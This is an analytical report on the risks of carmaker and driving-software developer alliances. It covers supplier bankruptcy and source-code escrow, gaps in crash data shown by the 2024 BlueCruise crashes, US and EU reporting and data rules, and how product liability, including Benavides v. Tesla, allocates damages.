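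### When the supplier goes bankrupt

A start-up may not last until 2042, though Bosch probably will. Luminar, an American lidar maker, filed for bankruptcy protection in December 2025. Its most important customer had been Volvo Cars, a separate company from the truck maker, which had fitted Luminar's lidar to the EX90, an electric SUV. Before the bankruptcy, Luminar told investors that it had claimed damages from Volvo, and in November Volvo ended the contract, saying that Luminar had failed to meet its obligations.

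Luminar said it would continue to supply hardware and software during the proceedings, and in January 2026 a competitor, MicroVision, agreed to buy its lidar business for $33 million. Such a sale can keep a product available, but in a US bankruptcy the buyer can generally choose which contracts to take over, so a manufacturer cannot count on the new owner to honour the seller's promises of support.

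Volvo was in a fairly good position because the EX90 also has cameras and radar, and its driver assistance did not depend on the lidar. Volvo had planned to use the lidar more fully through later updates, so owners mainly stood to lose a future improvement. A manufacturer that had bought its complete driving model from a developer that later went bankrupt would be much worse off.

American law partly protects a manufacturer whose software supplier goes bankrupt. If the supplier abandons the licence, the manufacturer can keep using the software for the rest of the licence term, provided it continues to pay the royalties. The supplier does not have to keep writing updates, however. German law has no equivalent rule, so a customer's position there is less certain.

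Source-code escrow is meant to fill this gap. The developer deposits its code with a neutral company, which releases it to the manufacturer if the developer goes bankrupt or stops maintaining the software. For ordinary software, the code and the tools to build it may be enough. A learned driving model needs more:

| What the developer deposits | What a new team could do with it |
|---|---|
| Source code and build tools | Rebuild the program that runs in the car |
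| The trained model | Reinstall the current version |
| Training data and labels | Retrain the model when a new fault appears |
| Test scenes, simulator and earlier results | Check that the retrained model is not worse elsewhere |
| Safety manual and safety case | See which assumptions the model depends on |
| Signing keys, or a way to replace them | Get the car to accept a new version |

Developers have good reason to resist depositing all of this, since it makes up most of their companies' value. The deposit also goes out of date. If the developer updates the cars every month but makes a deposit once a year, the manufacturer could receive software that is 11 versions old. A deposit that nobody has tried to use may also turn out to be incomplete, so the manufacturer should pay someone to rebuild the software from it, and ideally to retrain and test the model as well.

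Even with a complete deposit, a brand needs people who can work with it. Volkswagen has them, but many of the smaller brands that buy a complete driving system do not, and the files might be close to useless to them. These brands could share a maintenance team, because a developer that sells one common system to many brands can also leave them one common deposit. If the team cost $52 million a year, 26 brands could each pay $2 million. They would have to agree on this while the developer was still healthy, because it would be hard to assemble such a team in the weeks after a collapse.

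If no one can maintain the software, the manufacturer should at least be able to switch it off. A human can still drive a Level 2 car without its driver assistance, but a driverless truck that loses its developer's support has to stop running until someone gets back behind the wheel. Aurora plans to rely on a single supplier, AUMOVIO, for the "full lifecycle support" of its future hardware, and tells investors that it may be unable to find a replacement if that supplier fails to perform.

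## Who holds the driving and crash data

A developer can only repair a fault it knows about. If its model misses a stopped lorry, the evidence is in a car that another company built and a customer owns. The developer sees that evidence only if the car saved it and somebody passed it on.

### Four kinds of data

Raw sensor recordings are the unprocessed camera images and radar and lidar measurements. A car produces too much of this data to keep. Eight cameras that each take 30 pictures a second, at 2 million pixels and 1.5 bytes per pixel, generate about 2.6 terabytes an hour before compression. The car therefore overwrites almost everything and saves a short clip only when triggered by an event such as hard braking or airbag deployment.

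Engineers train the driving model on fleet data, a selection of clips from many cars, often with the objects labeled. System logs are much smaller and record which functions were on, which software version the car was running, what warnings it gave and when the driver took over. Crash records cover the last few seconds before an impact, and the most common kind is stored in the module that controls the airbags.

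| Data | Who usually collects it | Who may use it | Why the other firm needs it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Raw sensor recordings | The firm that controls the driving computer | That firm, within privacy law and the owner's terms | To see what was in front of the car |
| Fleet data for training | The developer, or the manufacturer if the cars report to its servers | Whoever the contract allows, usually at least the developer | The manufacturer needs to know whether the training covers its own cars |
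| System logs | Each firm, from its own computers | Each firm, for its own part | To match the model's decisions with what the brakes and driver did |
| Crash records | The manufacturer | The owner, investigators, and others with consent or a court order | The developer needs them to find the fault |

Under the US Driver Privacy Act of 2015, the data in a car's event data recorder, normally part of the airbag module, belongs to the owner or lessee. The act does not cover data the car has already sent to the manufacturer. The terms the owner accepted mostly govern that data. Ford, for example, requires drivers to agree to share data before they first use BlueCruise, according to the NTSB, but owners can opt out later and keep using it.

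Between two firms, access to a recording matters more than ownership, because both can have a full copy. But a firm may not want to share a recording that could be used in court to prove it was at fault, and a carmaker may not want its footage to improve a model that its competitors also buy.

Suppose collecting useful clips would cost one brand $3 million a year and make a shared model worth $1 million more to each of 26 brands. The clips would be worth $26 million in total, but the brand collecting them would get only $1 million of that, so it would collect them only if the developer paid. A developer with many customers therefore has a good reason to have the cars report straight to its own servers.

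Privacy and security laws can also prevent a company from sharing recordings with its partner. In Europe, a clip that shows faces, number plates or a driver's route is usually personal data, so a manufacturer needs a legal basis for sharing it. Under 2021 rules, China classifies video of a car's surroundings as "important data" if it shows faces or number plates. Companies must store this video in China and pass a security assessment before sending it abroad. A European manufacturer with a Chinese developer may therefore have to search for the same fault in two separate sets of data.

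Alliances seldom publish their data terms. The public terms of the split between Cariad and Bosch, for example, do not specify who gets recordings from the cars that go on sale in 2027. Even when a US-listed company has to file a contract with the securities regulator, it may black out terms that are not material to investors and that it treats as confidential.

### How a near miss disappears between two firms

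Suppose the driving model fails to recognise a stopped lorry, and the driver brakes hard just in time. The developer's computer records that the driver took over, which drivers do many times a day for harmless reasons. The manufacturer's brake module records an emergency stop, but not what was in front of the car. Neither firm can tell from its own log that the model missed a lorry.

To find this out, someone has to combine the two logs, and their clocks have to agree. If the clocks are half a second apart and the car is travelling at 110 km/h, the combined record shows the lorry 15 metres from where it was.

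Even a full crash record may show the manufacturer only that the car did not brake. To find out why, an engineer has to run the same version of the model on the images from the crash, and usually only the developer can do that. The developer may have the model and the tools but not the images, because the car sent its data to the manufacturer or saved none.

Crashes missing from the data also undermine contracts based on results. Suppose the developer promises at most one serious crash per 100 million kilometres, and the fleet has 30 in a billion kilometres, three times the promised rate. If the firms hear of only six of them, they will calculate a rate of 0.6 per 100 million kilometres, and the developer will appear to have kept its promise.

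A good data clause would therefore specify which events make the car save a clip, how quickly each firm receives it, which clock both firms use and who can decrypt the files. These terms are easy to write and check, so the difficulty of describing future events is a weak reason for alliances to leave them out.

### What the BlueCruise cars recorded

The two fatal BlueCruise crashes of 2024 show that a lot of data can be missing even when one company is in charge. Each Ford had several devices that might have recorded the crash, but the NTSB obtained very different amounts of data from them.

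| Source | San Antonio | Philadelphia |
|---|---|---|
| Airbag module: speed, pedals, steering | Last 5 seconds | Last 5 seconds |
| Driver-monitoring module: where the driver looked | Last 5 seconds | Last 5 seconds |
| BlueCruise module: detected vehicles, warnings, forward images | Nothing | Last 2 seconds, with very low-resolution images |
| Continuous data sent to Ford | Stopped 5½ minutes before the crash | Nothing from the trip |
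| Driver alerts sent to Ford | Last data 6 seconds before the crash | An alert 26 seconds before the crash |

The San Antonio police read the airbag module themselves, but investigators needed Ford's help to read the other modules. Ford, in turn, needed a special tool from the driver-monitoring system's supplier to read that system's data. The NTSB notes that without this help, neither it nor the police could even have established whether BlueCruise was on.

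For an alliance, the investigation's most important finding about data may be that Ford could not read one of the crash records without its supplier's help, even though it had sold the cars under its own name. The supplier cooperated, but one that expected to be sued might be slower to help, and a bankrupt one might have no staff left to do so. A manufacturer that puts software into escrow should make sure the deposit includes the decryption tools.

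The BlueCruise module recorded nothing in San Antonio, so there is no record of whether any sensor detected the stopped Honda. Nobody knows why the data is missing. Ford suggested a sudden loss of power, but police photographs and video show the car's hazard lights flashing after the crash. In Philadelphia the module worked as designed, but it recorded only two seconds of data, in which the Ford travelled about 65 metres. That was too little for investigators to establish how the car in front had moved before it swerved away.

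Neither car recorded whether the function that adjusts its speed to the limit was on, because Ford had not designed either car to store that information. Investigators could infer that the function was off in Philadelphia only because the Ford was so far above the limit. If it had been going 60 mph in the 45 mph zone, which is within the function's tolerance, they could not have told from its speed alone.

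### Accurate logs of wrong conclusions

A complete log can still be misleading. The driver-monitoring module classified the driver as attentive throughout the last five seconds before the San Antonio crash, with medium to high confidence. He had looked at the road for only about one second of that time, in three short glances that each reset the timer for the next warning. Investigators could see this only because the module had stored where he was looking as well as its classification.

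The data Ford had received showed two alerts in the last 30 seconds before the crash, each issued because the driver had looked away for at least five seconds. By aligning the timestamps in that data with those of the module, the NTSB was able to calculate that the driver had looked away for 14 to 20 of those 30 seconds.

In Philadelphia, the module recorded the driver as looking towards the windscreen for all five seconds, but the one image it saved showed her holding a rectangular object at the top of the steering wheel. Investigators recreated her position in another Mach-E and found that the system classified looking at a phone held there as looking at the road.

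Some drivers deliberately deceive the monitoring system. 法治周末's *当汽车越来越智能，谁为方向盘上的风险买单* (2026), a discussion among lawyers in a Chinese legal newspaper, describes a drunk driver who switched on driver assistance in September 2025, used a previously installed device to defeat the monitoring, and went to sleep in the passenger seat. The log from such a car might well indicate that the driver was using the system properly.

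Alliances should therefore keep some of the images and measurements behind each verdict from the monitoring software. Otherwise, the only evidence of whether the software worked comes from the firm that wrote it.

### No US duty to record

US rules do not require event data recorders to store data on driver assistance. In 2024, NHTSA extended the required recording from 5 to 20 seconds and raised the frequency from 2 to 10 times a second, but it did not add a requirement for automation data. It had planned to propose one but took the proposal off its agenda in 2025. The NTSB had been asking for such requirements since 2017 and calls the inaction "alarming". It points out that the EU has required recorders covering safety and accident-avoidance systems in new car models since July 2022 and in all new cars since July 2024.

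The NTSB now recommends that every new car capable of Level 2 automation record whether the system was available and engaged, whether it rejected a driver's attempt to engage it, what alerts it gave and which faults occurred. The minimum list includes emergency braking, collision warning, driver monitoring and the lane functions. It omits speed assistance, whose status was missing in both crashes, but allows for other systems that NHTSA considers necessary.

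The proposal would also bring these data under the existing recorder regulation, which already requires the manufacturer to make a reading tool commercially available. An investigator, or the other firm in an alliance, could then read the data without relying on the goodwill of the company that controls access.

### How manufacturers learn of crashes

Ford found out about the San Antonio crash nearly two weeks later, from a post on an online forum. It learned of the Philadelphia crash after about a month, when NTSB investigators contacted it.

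The BlueCruise data that Ford's cars sent back did not include whether an airbag had deployed. The cars also had an emergency-call function, which was probably not enabled in the San Antonio crash. In the Philadelphia crash it called 911, but the crash data that reached Ford did not show whether BlueCruise was on. Ford thus had one source that could show a crash and another that could show BlueCruise use, but had not connected them. An incomplete contract cannot explain this gap, because both sources belonged to Ford. It seems more likely that Ford designed the systems before the need to connect them arose, since it had built its data programmes to evaluate BlueCruise rather than to find crashes.

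Other manufacturers seem to miss crashes too. According to the NTSB, Tesla reported 2,439 crashes involving Level 2 systems to NHTSA between July 2021 and December 2025, about 85% of the total. The next two manufacturers reported 99 and 60, eight reported between 10 and 31, and nine reported fewer than 10. Tesla learned of 83% of the crashes it reported from data its cars sent. The NTSB's percentages imply that the other manufacturers reported about 430 crashes in total and learned of only about a quarter of them this way.

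Ford submitted 35 reports. Only two list vehicle data as the source, and one of those says that the driver had reported the crash.

These counts do not show whether Tesla's system is more dangerous, because NHTSA does not have data on how far cars were driven with each system on. Tesla drivers may also use their system more often. But more than half of the 2023 cars from nine other large manufacturers had lane centring and so could operate at Level 2, and the NTSB concludes that the crash database is probably incomplete. A company that monitors its cars closely reports more crashes, which makes its safety record look worse.

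Tesla's data also gives it considerable influence over how the public sees its system. Claims Journal's *Senators Ask for Review of Tesla's 'Full Self-Driving' Safety Data* (2026) reports that two US senators asked NHTSA in June to examine the crash statistics Tesla publishes. Outsiders can question Tesla's method, but they cannot calculate a better figure without the underlying records.

### The US crash-reporting order

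NHTSA collects these reports under a standing order it first issued in 2021. The current version, the *Third Amended Standing General Order 2021-01* (2025), took effect on 16 June 2025 and runs until April 2028.

A company must report a crash on a public road within five days of learning about it if someone died or went to hospital, an airbag deployed, or a vehicle hit a pedestrian, cyclist or other vulnerable road user. This applies if the system was on at any time during the crash or the 30 seconds before it. At Level 3 and above, the company must also report within five days if a vehicle had to be towed away, and send monthly reports of many minor crashes. Fines for violations can reach $27,874 a day.

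The order applies to developers as well as manufacturers. The companies it names include Aurora, PACCAR and suppliers such as Mobileye, Bosch and Nvidia. But when two of them share responsibility for a vehicle, only one has to report a crash, unless the other has materially different information. NHTSA's *Supporting Statements Part A* (2026) explains that duplicate reports had added little to investigations and sometimes caused confusion.

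Requiring only one report is reasonable if the aim is to count crashes, but in an alliance the second report also confirmed that both firms knew about the crash. Under the present rule, a manufacturer can report that the car hit a stopped lorry, and the developer, which never received the images, has nothing different to add. The order makes each firm responsible for ensuring that one of them reports, but does not require them to exchange recordings.

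The deadline also depends on when a company learns of a crash. Under the order, a news story, a customer's complaint or an unverified claim in a lawsuit is enough to start the five days. But a company doesn't have to report crashes it hasn't heard about, and the order does not require it to install anything to detect them. This slightly discourages companies from looking for crashes. The NTSB has proposed requiring new cars capable of Level 2 to notify the manufacturer automatically of any crash that meets the reporting criteria. In an alliance, the contract would still have to require the manufacturer to pass that notice to the developer.

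Companies may ask NHTSA to keep three items in a report confidential: the version of the driving system, whether the car was in the conditions the system was designed for, and the description of what happened. NHTSA still sees them. But if several brands used the same model and each had one similar crash, these details would help one brand recognise its own problem in another's report. Without them, the regulator or the developer would have to notice the pattern.

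The reports also vary in quality. NHTSA says companies sometimes classified Level 2 systems as automated driving, or the reverse, and that it is working with them to correct this.

In May 2026 NHTSA asked for approval to continue collecting the data for another three years. After considering 14 public comments, it left the order unchanged. It expects up to 3,704 initial Level 2 reports a year, more than the roughly 2,900 crashes that manufacturers reported in the first four and a half years. NHTSA calls this a high-end estimate, but even half as many would be a steep increase.

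### What the EU Data Act gives car owners

Since 12 September 2025, the EU's Data Act has given the owner or lessee of a car a right to data from it. They can get the data free and can tell the company that holds it to send it to someone else, such as a repair shop, an insurer or a developer. That recipient may have to pay the company reasonable compensation. Manufacturers must also build direct access to the data into products that reach the market after 12 September 2026, where this is relevant and technically feasible.

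The company that holds the data may use the non-personal part only if its contract with the user allows it. A manufacturer and a developer therefore cannot decide on their own how to use fleet data.

In principle, a developer whose partner refuses to share data could ask the cars' owners to request it. This would be slow, since each owner has to make a request. The recipient is also not allowed to use the data to develop a competing car. The act bars the large platform companies that the EU has designated as gatekeepers from receiving data this way, which probably rules out Waymo because its parent company, Alphabet, is a gatekeeper.

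The act covers data that the holder has or can easily obtain, and does not require cars to store more. If the BlueCruise crashes had happened in Europe today, the owners could have asked for the speeds and alerts that Ford had received, but not for the status of speed assistance, which the cars never stored. The act is also aimed at raw and lightly processed data, not at conclusions produced by a company's proprietary software. A driving model's classification of a lorry as a bridge may well fall outside it, although an investigator would want that information.

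Trade secrets can also limit access, but the company must first identify them and try to agree on protective measures, such as a confidentiality agreement. If the two sides cannot agree, or the recipient breaks the agreement, the company can withhold the data. Even with such measures, it can refuse in exceptional cases if it shows that disclosure would very probably cause it serious economic damage. It must explain a refusal in writing and notify the national authority, and the user can challenge the refusal. In an alliance, the manufacturer may hold data that contains the developer's secrets, so the developer's objections can affect whether an owner gets the data.

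The Data Act helps owners get independent repairs more than it helps explain why a model failed. Vehicle regulations are more useful for investigating failures. UN Regulation 157 requires Level 3 cars to record when the system was on, when it prompted the driver to take over and when the driver did so. Regulation 171 requires manufacturers of driver-assistance systems to monitor for safety-critical events on the road and report them to the approval authority. Someone hit by a car they do not own has no user rights under the Data Act and may need a court order to get the data.

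### Independent checks in Shanghai

In China, a third party already examines crash data for some manufacturers. Several Chinese carmakers promise to cover part of the losses when a car crashes with driver assistance on. The exact timing can decide a claim, so a carmaker that alone holds the log decides for itself whether it owes money. XPeng's 2025 terms, for example, cover some functions until five seconds after they switch off, according to Gasgoo's *The "Three Hurdles" of Smart Driving Insurance* (2026). A driver who crashes four seconds after taking over may receive money, while one who crashes after six seconds does not.

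The Shanghai Motor Vehicle Inspection Center runs a verification system that covers 180,000 vehicles from three sub-brands. When an owner files a claim through the carmaker's app, the system analyses the vehicle's logs, dashcam footage and accident details, and produces a report within 30 seconds to five minutes. It issued more than 500 reports in 2025, and 95% of the claims qualified. Some owners received their money the next day. Owners receive an explanation when the system rejects a claim, but the centre's Teng Tianyi did not disclose which conditions accounted for the rejected 5%.

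This is a real improvement on leaving the decision to the carmaker. The dashcam footage is especially useful, because it can contradict the log.

But the 95% is the share of claims that met the terms of the carmakers' schemes. It doesn't measure how often the centre was right, which would require comparing its reports with separate evidence, such as a physical examination of the cars. It also doesn't measure how safe the systems are, because the centre checks only crashes for which owners file claims and doesn't compare crashes with the distance driven.

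It is also unclear how well the checks would detect a log that was wrong from the start. In San Antonio, an authentic, unaltered log listed a distracted driver as attentive. A check only for tampering would not have caught the error.

The reports determine whether an owner qualifies for a payment, which does not require establishing why the car crashed or whether the manufacturer or the developer caused it. Courts and insurers will increasingly need to know both. In October 2026 the Beijing Financial Court, the city's financial regulator and the Insurance Association of China published a joint analysis that covers rules of evidence for vehicle data in insurance disputes, 法治周末 reports. To separate the two firms' contributions, an inspection centre would have to replay the crash, which would take much longer than five minutes and require the sensor images, the brake log on the same clock and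 the version of the model that was running.

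## Whom an injured person can claim from

Establishing which firm's mistake caused a crash can take years, and an injured person mostly needs one company or insurer that has to pay. Suppose a car running a developer's driving model hits a broken-down delivery van on a motorway at night. The woman in the van survives, but her injuries cost her $1 million. The man in the car was looking at his phone, and an update two months earlier had made the model worse at recognising stationary vans.

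She can make an ordinary traffic claim against the car's driver or owner, and an insurer usually pays it. She can also make a product liability claim against a company that made or sold a defective product. The value of each claim depends on the country and on how much of the driving the car was doing. Suppose first that the car was using driver assistance, so the man was still the driver.

### Europe's new rules for defective software

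In the EU, she would normally start with the car's insurer. Liability insurance is compulsory, victims can claim directly from the insurer, and the minimum cover for injuries is €1.3 million per victim or €6.45 million per accident, depending on the country. In Germany she would not have to show that the driver did anything wrong, because the car's keeper is liable for injuries the car causes in operation. She would probably receive the full $1 million without anyone examining the driving model.

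The insurer could then take over the victim's claim against the companies. In European traffic cases, product liability law therefore often determines who finally pays rather than whether the victim is paid. It matters more to an injured driver, because the driver's liability insurance does not cover the driver's own injuries.

The European Union's *Directive (EU) 2024/2853 of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2024) will replace rules from 1985 for products placed on the market after 8 December 2026. (The original text said 9 December, and the EU corrected it in May.) The date applies to each car individually, so a car that its maker first supplied in November 2026 stays under the old rules even if it crashes in 2030, while an identical car supplied in January 2027 falls under the new ones.

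Under both sets of rules, the victim has to prove that the product was defective, that she suffered damage and that the defect caused it, but not that a company was careless. The new directive makes it much clearer that she can bring this claim over software.

| Article | Rule | Effect in the van crash |
|---|---|---|
| 4(1) | Software is a product | The driving model counts, whether it runs in the car or in the cloud |
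| 4(10) | A firm that puts its name on a product counts as its manufacturer | The brand on the car is liable even if another company built it |
| 8(1) | The makers of the finished product and of a defective component are both liable | She can claim from the manufacturer and the developer |
| 11(2) | A firm cannot escape by showing that a software defect arose after the sale, if the software was under the manufacturer's control | The faulty update counts |
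| 12(1) | Firms liable for the same damage are jointly and severally liable | She can collect the whole $1 million from either firm |
| 14 | A firm that has paid can seek recourse from the others | The firms settle their shares later |

Joint and several liability is especially useful when two firms built the system. If the developer has gone bankrupt, the manufacturer still owes the full amount. An agreement between the firms to cap the developer's share does not limit what the victim can claim, because Article 15 bars contracts from doing so. The driver's phone use does not reduce the victim's claim either, because under Article 13 only her own fault, or that of someone she is responsible for, can reduce it.

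The rule about names could also apply more widely than carmakers expect. In December 2024 the EU's Court of Justice held, under the old directive, that Ford's Italian distributor could count as the producer of a Mondeo built by a German Ford company, because the distributor shared its name with the trademark on the car. A developer's badge on another company's car is a harder case, because it may make the developer look like a maker of the whole car or may only identify a component.

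If the developer is based outside the EU, the victim can also claim from whoever imported the software or from the developer's authorised representative in the EU. The manufacturer may be the importer.

### When the parts work and the car does not

In a variation of this case, the update was harmless and the model recognised the van at 80 metres, as its specification required, but this heavy car needed 93 metres to stop. The car is probably defective and the model probably isn't, so the victim can claim from the manufacturer but not the developer. Even if a court found the model defective, the developer would escape liability under Article 11(1)(f) if it proved that the defect came from the car's design or the manufacturer's instructions.

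European law thus makes the manufacturer pay for integration failures, even if neither firm had agreed to check for them. This gives the manufacturer a strong reason to run the braking test, but leaves the developer with less reason to ask whether anyone has run it.

Article 8(2) treats a company as the manufacturer if it substantially modifies a vehicle outside the original manufacturer's control and then puts it into service. In Europe, this would probably apply to a developer that bought trucks and had them refitted without the truck maker's consent, as Aurora may have done with its International trucks in the United States. If the truck maker consented, the modification would be within its control and it could be liable too.

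### Updates, and the years after a partnership ends

A manufacturer is liable for updates that it "authorises or consents to", even if the developer wrote and sent them. It cannot defend itself by saying that it was unable to inspect the updated AI model. It is also liable if a car becomes unsafe because a necessary update never arrived, provided the software was still under the manufacturer's control.

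Control includes the ability to supply updates, "themselves or via a third party". If the developer goes bankrupt and nobody else can retrain the model, the manufacturer might argue that it has lost control and so is not liable for the missing repair. A company that had arranged no escrow would then be better off in court than one that had prepared for the bankruptcy. Courts could avoid this perverse result by pointing out that the manufacturer could still send an update that switches the function off.

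Claims also expire ten years after the product reached the market, or 25 years if an injury was slow to appear. An ordinary update does not restart the period, but a substantial modification does. For the first Volkswagens with the Cariad and Bosch software, due in 2027, claims will start to expire in 2037. If owners keep these cars until 2042, someone injured by a faulty update in the last five years could have no claim under the directive. The victim would still have the traffic claim and could sue for negligence under national law.

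A small developer may end up paying nothing. Suppose the manufacturer pays the victim $1 million, and a court would attribute 70% of the harm to the model. The manufacturer could normally recover $700,000 from the developer. But Article 12(2) expressly upholds a contract in which the manufacturer gave up this right, if the developer was a small enterprise (roughly, fewer than 50 staff) when it put the software on the market. The test includes partner and linked companies, so a large group cannot qualify through a tiny subsidiary. With larger developers, whether the manufacturer can recover the money depends on national law and the contract.

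### Proving a defect in a learned model

A product is defective if it lacks the safety that the public is entitled to expect or that the law requires. The recitals (introductory explanatory paragraphs) of the European Union's adopted text (2024) state that a warning is not enough to make an otherwise defective product safe. They also count some misuse as foreseeable use, such as a machine operator's lapse of concentration, and drivers of Level 2 cars are well known to look away. The recitals therefore reject two arguments that manufacturers often make about Level 2 systems, that the manual warned the driver and that the driver should have paid attention.

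A crash with driver assistance on does not always mean the car was defective. A car is not defective merely because a better one exists, and courts may decide that the public does not expect a Level 2 system to detect everything. A claim may be easier if it concerns the automatic emergency braking, because that system's whole purpose is to prevent damage, and under Article 7 courts must consider whether such a product failed in its purpose.

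The victim still has to show what went wrong inside software that she cannot examine. If she presents enough evidence to make her claim plausible, the court can order a defendant to disclose relevant evidence. The defendant may have to compile new documents that explain the data, although the court must keep the request proportionate and protect trade secrets. If the defendant does not comply, the court must presume that the product was defective.

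This works less well when two firms hold the evidence. The directive covers evidence at the defendant's disposal and leaves disclosure by third parties to national law. If the victim sues only the manufacturer, it may truthfully reply that the developer has the model and the recordings. She would do better to sue both from the start. The manufacturer, too, may be unable to rebut a presumption without the developer's files. Reed Smith's *EU Product Liability Directive* (2026), a law firm's note to clients, advises companies to secure access to such information in their supplier contracts.

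A car is also presumed defective if it lacks a recorder that the law requires. This rule would have helped with the missing speed-assistance status in the BlueCruise crashes only if a law had required the car to store it.

If technical complexity makes proof excessively difficult, the victim needs to show only that the product was likely defective, or that the defect likely caused the harm. The recitals give machine learning as an example of such complexity, and the victim does not have to explain how the AI works. The firms can rebut all of these presumptions. One way would be to replay the crash with the old and new versions of the model, so they have a reason to keep both.

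A developer might also argue that nobody could have discovered the fault. This "development risk" defence depends on the most advanced knowledge available anywhere, not on what the developer's own engineers knew. It also covers the whole period the product was under the manufacturer's control. If other cars had sent back records of near misses with stationary vans, the defence would probably fail. The defence seems unsuited to most failures of driving models, because an engineer who thought to test the scene could have found them.

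### Late national laws

EU countries have to write these rules into national law by 9 December 2026, and many will be late. By late summer, according to Reed Smith, only Hungary, Croatia and Lithuania had finished, and twelve countries had drafts. Greece, Luxembourg, Malta, Portugal and Spain had shown no public progress. The Bundestag scheduled its vote on the German bill for 8 October (Hausding, 2026, *Abstimmung über Modernisierung des Produkthaftungsrechts*). The bill passed and applies from 9 December (Nicolas, 2026, *Neues Produkthaftungsrecht*). In Austria, parliament still had no government bill on 4 December (Januschewsky, 2026, *Neue Produkthaftung*).

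The delay could affect the van driver's claim. Under EU case law, she cannot rely on a directive alone against a private company. An Austrian court would have to interpret existing Austrian law in line with the new directive as far as that law's wording allows. If that was not enough, she might have to sue the Austrian state for her loss.

National versions of the directive also differ. Finland will keep its long-standing exclusion of the development risk defence, while Germany retains the defence for cars. Finland and Sweden have proposed wording that may make it easier for victims to use the presumption for complex cases. The directive does not expressly allow countries to vary the threshold for using the presumption, so the courts may have to decide whether they can.

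### *Benavides* and the driver's share

In the United States, the victim would sue under state law. The driver's insurance might cover little of a large loss, because many states require only $25,000 or $30,000 of coverage per injured person. Suing the companies is therefore often the only way to recover such a loss.

In the leading Level 2 case, George McGee was driving a Tesla Model S on Autopilot in Key Largo, Florida, on 25 April 2019 when he bent down to look for his phone. According to Insurance Journal (2026), the car went through an intersection at about 62 mph. It hit a parked Chevrolet, which struck Naibel Benavides Leon and her boyfriend, Dillon Angulo, who were standing nearby. She died and he was seriously injured.

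The U.S. District Court for the Southern District of Florida (2025) lists four claims against Tesla: defective design, failure to warn, defective manufacture and negligent misrepresentation. Judge Beth Bloom let the defective design and failure to warn claims go to trial. A manufacturing defect means one car differs from its intended design, which is rarely the problem with software because every car gets the same copy. A design defect means the intended design itself is unreasonably dangerous. Depending on the state, a court asks what ordinary consumers would expect, or whether a reasonable alternative design would have reduced the risk at an acceptable cost.

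The plaintiffs argued that Tesla should have monitored drivers better and kept Autopilot off roads it was not designed for. According to Claims Journal (2025), Tesla maintained that its features were meant for "fully attentive" drivers with their hands on the wheel. McGee conceded that he had not been driving safely. Bloom ruled that this did not automatically make him solely responsible, partly because he had testified that he expected Autopilot to avoid the collision (Stempel, 2025, *Tesla Fails to End Florida Lawsuit Over Fatal Model S Crash*). She also thought a jury could find the warnings inadequate, since drivers might struggle to find Autopilot's risks in a manual on the car's touchscreen.

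CarComplaints' *Benavides v. Tesla* reports that in August 2025 the jury found Tesla 33% responsible. WSHB, a law firm that defends companies, calls it the first US verdict to hold Tesla liable for a death tied directly to Autopilot's operation. Autoblog's *Tesla Fails to Overturn $243 Million Verdict in Fatal Autopilot Crash* lists $19.5 million for Benavides Leon's estate, $23.1 million for Angulo, and $200 million in punitive damages, which are added to compensation to punish the defendant. McGee had already settled, and Tesla had reportedly turned down a $60 million settlement.

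Under comparative fault, the jury assigns each responsible party a percentage of the fault. Florida has abolished joint and several liability for most such claims, so Tesla owes only its own share of the compensation. If Tesla's $42.6 million is 33% of the total, the victims' full loss was about $129 million, and Tesla does not have to pay the other $86 million.

If a Florida jury divided the blame for the van crash in the same way, the companies would owe the victim $330,000. The driver would owe $670,000, but if he had only $30,000 of insurance and no savings, she would collect $360,000 of her $1 million. Punitive damages could greatly increase that amount, but they require much worse conduct than selling a defective product. Under the EU directive, the manufacturer would owe her the whole loss, whatever the driver's share. Some American states have also kept joint and several liability,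 at least for medical costs and lost earnings.

Bloom upheld the verdict against Tesla in February 2026, and Tesla appealed to the Eleventh Circuit. The U.S. Chamber of Commerce (2026) lists the appeal as pending, with briefs filed in July. Florida's attorney general, joined by those of Alabama and Georgia, wants the court to throw out the judgment or at least limit punitive damages to three times the compensatory damages Tesla owes, according to Electrek. That limit would cut Tesla's total from about $243 million to about $170 million. 快科技's *Model S自动驾驶致路人死亡 特斯拉被判赔2.4亿美元！三州总检察长要求撤销判决* (2026), a Chinese summary of Electrek's reporting, says that a Florida bill to limit the liability of companies that make driver-assistance systems died in committee in March.

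Tesla built both the car and the driving software, so the jury only had to divide the blame between one company and one driver. In an alliance, a jury might also have to divide the companies' share between the partners. Many states hold the seller of a finished car responsible for its defective parts, which would protect the victim if the developer could not pay.

### Should the driver bear it alone?

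In *Litigating Partial Autonomy*, Robertson (2024) argues that the driver and the manufacturer should share liability when driver assistance fails. She thinks current law mostly allows this already, and she defends it as fair. Driving with a Level 2 system is a joint task. The system handles routine driving, which makes the human less ready for an emergency, and advertising that exaggerates the system's abilities encourages people to relax further. She would place liability on whoever can avoid harm at the lowest cost and has the best means of making the system safer, which is often the manufacturer.

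Manufacturers reply that a Level 2 system needs constant human supervision and that the driver accepted this task. This argument has some force, because only the driver can put down the phone, and a driver who expected the manufacturer to pay for everything might take less care. The *Brief of the Chamber of Commerce of the United States of America*, which the Chamber filed in *Benavides* with tort-reform, insurance and technology groups, supports Tesla and, in its summary, objects to a duty to adopt features that are not standard in the industry. A jury also sees one terrible crash but not the crashes that the system prevented.

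But the manufacturer chooses the driver monitoring, the speed limits and the roads on which the system works. A better camera or a lower speed limit protects people from every driver of that model, while the manufacturers' position relies on each of those drivers staying alert for hours with little to do. The BlueCruise crashes also showed that monitoring can classify a distracted driver as attentive. If only the driver were liable, the manufacturer would have little legal reason to correct this. Shared liability seems better because it gives each party some reason to take care, as it did for the two firms in the double moral hazard example.

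Robertson also recommends that customers sue for fraud or breach of warranty when a company overstates what its system can do, because such suits can make the company pay before anyone gets hurt. The Ninth Circuit has since made this harder by undoing class certification in a lawsuit over Tesla's self-driving claims, according to Law360's *Transpo Tracker*. Buyers can still sue individually, but few would hire a lawyer to recover part of a car's price.

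Dickinson (2026) argues in *Law Proofing the Future*, which is not about cars, that courts can handle new technology with general rules and seldom need special statutes. *Benavides* partly supports this view, since a jury applied ordinary product liability law to Autopilot. But the appeal is still undecided more than seven years after the 2019 crash, and a manufacturer may have replaced the software many times in that period.

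### The American supplier's exception

If the driving model is defective, an American victim can in principle sue both the manufacturer and the developer under state law. Under federal vehicle safety law, meeting a federal safety standard does not exempt a company from these claims. A developer may object that software is a service rather than a product, and American courts have not fully settled this. The AI LEAD Act, a bill that Senators Dick Durbin and Josh Hawley introduced in September 2025, would treat AI systems as products under federal law.

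The case is harder when the model works as specified but the car cannot stop in time. Under the component-parts doctrine, a supplier of a sound part is generally not liable for a dangerous product that someone else makes with it, because a maker of ordinary bolts, for example, should not have to study every machine that uses them.

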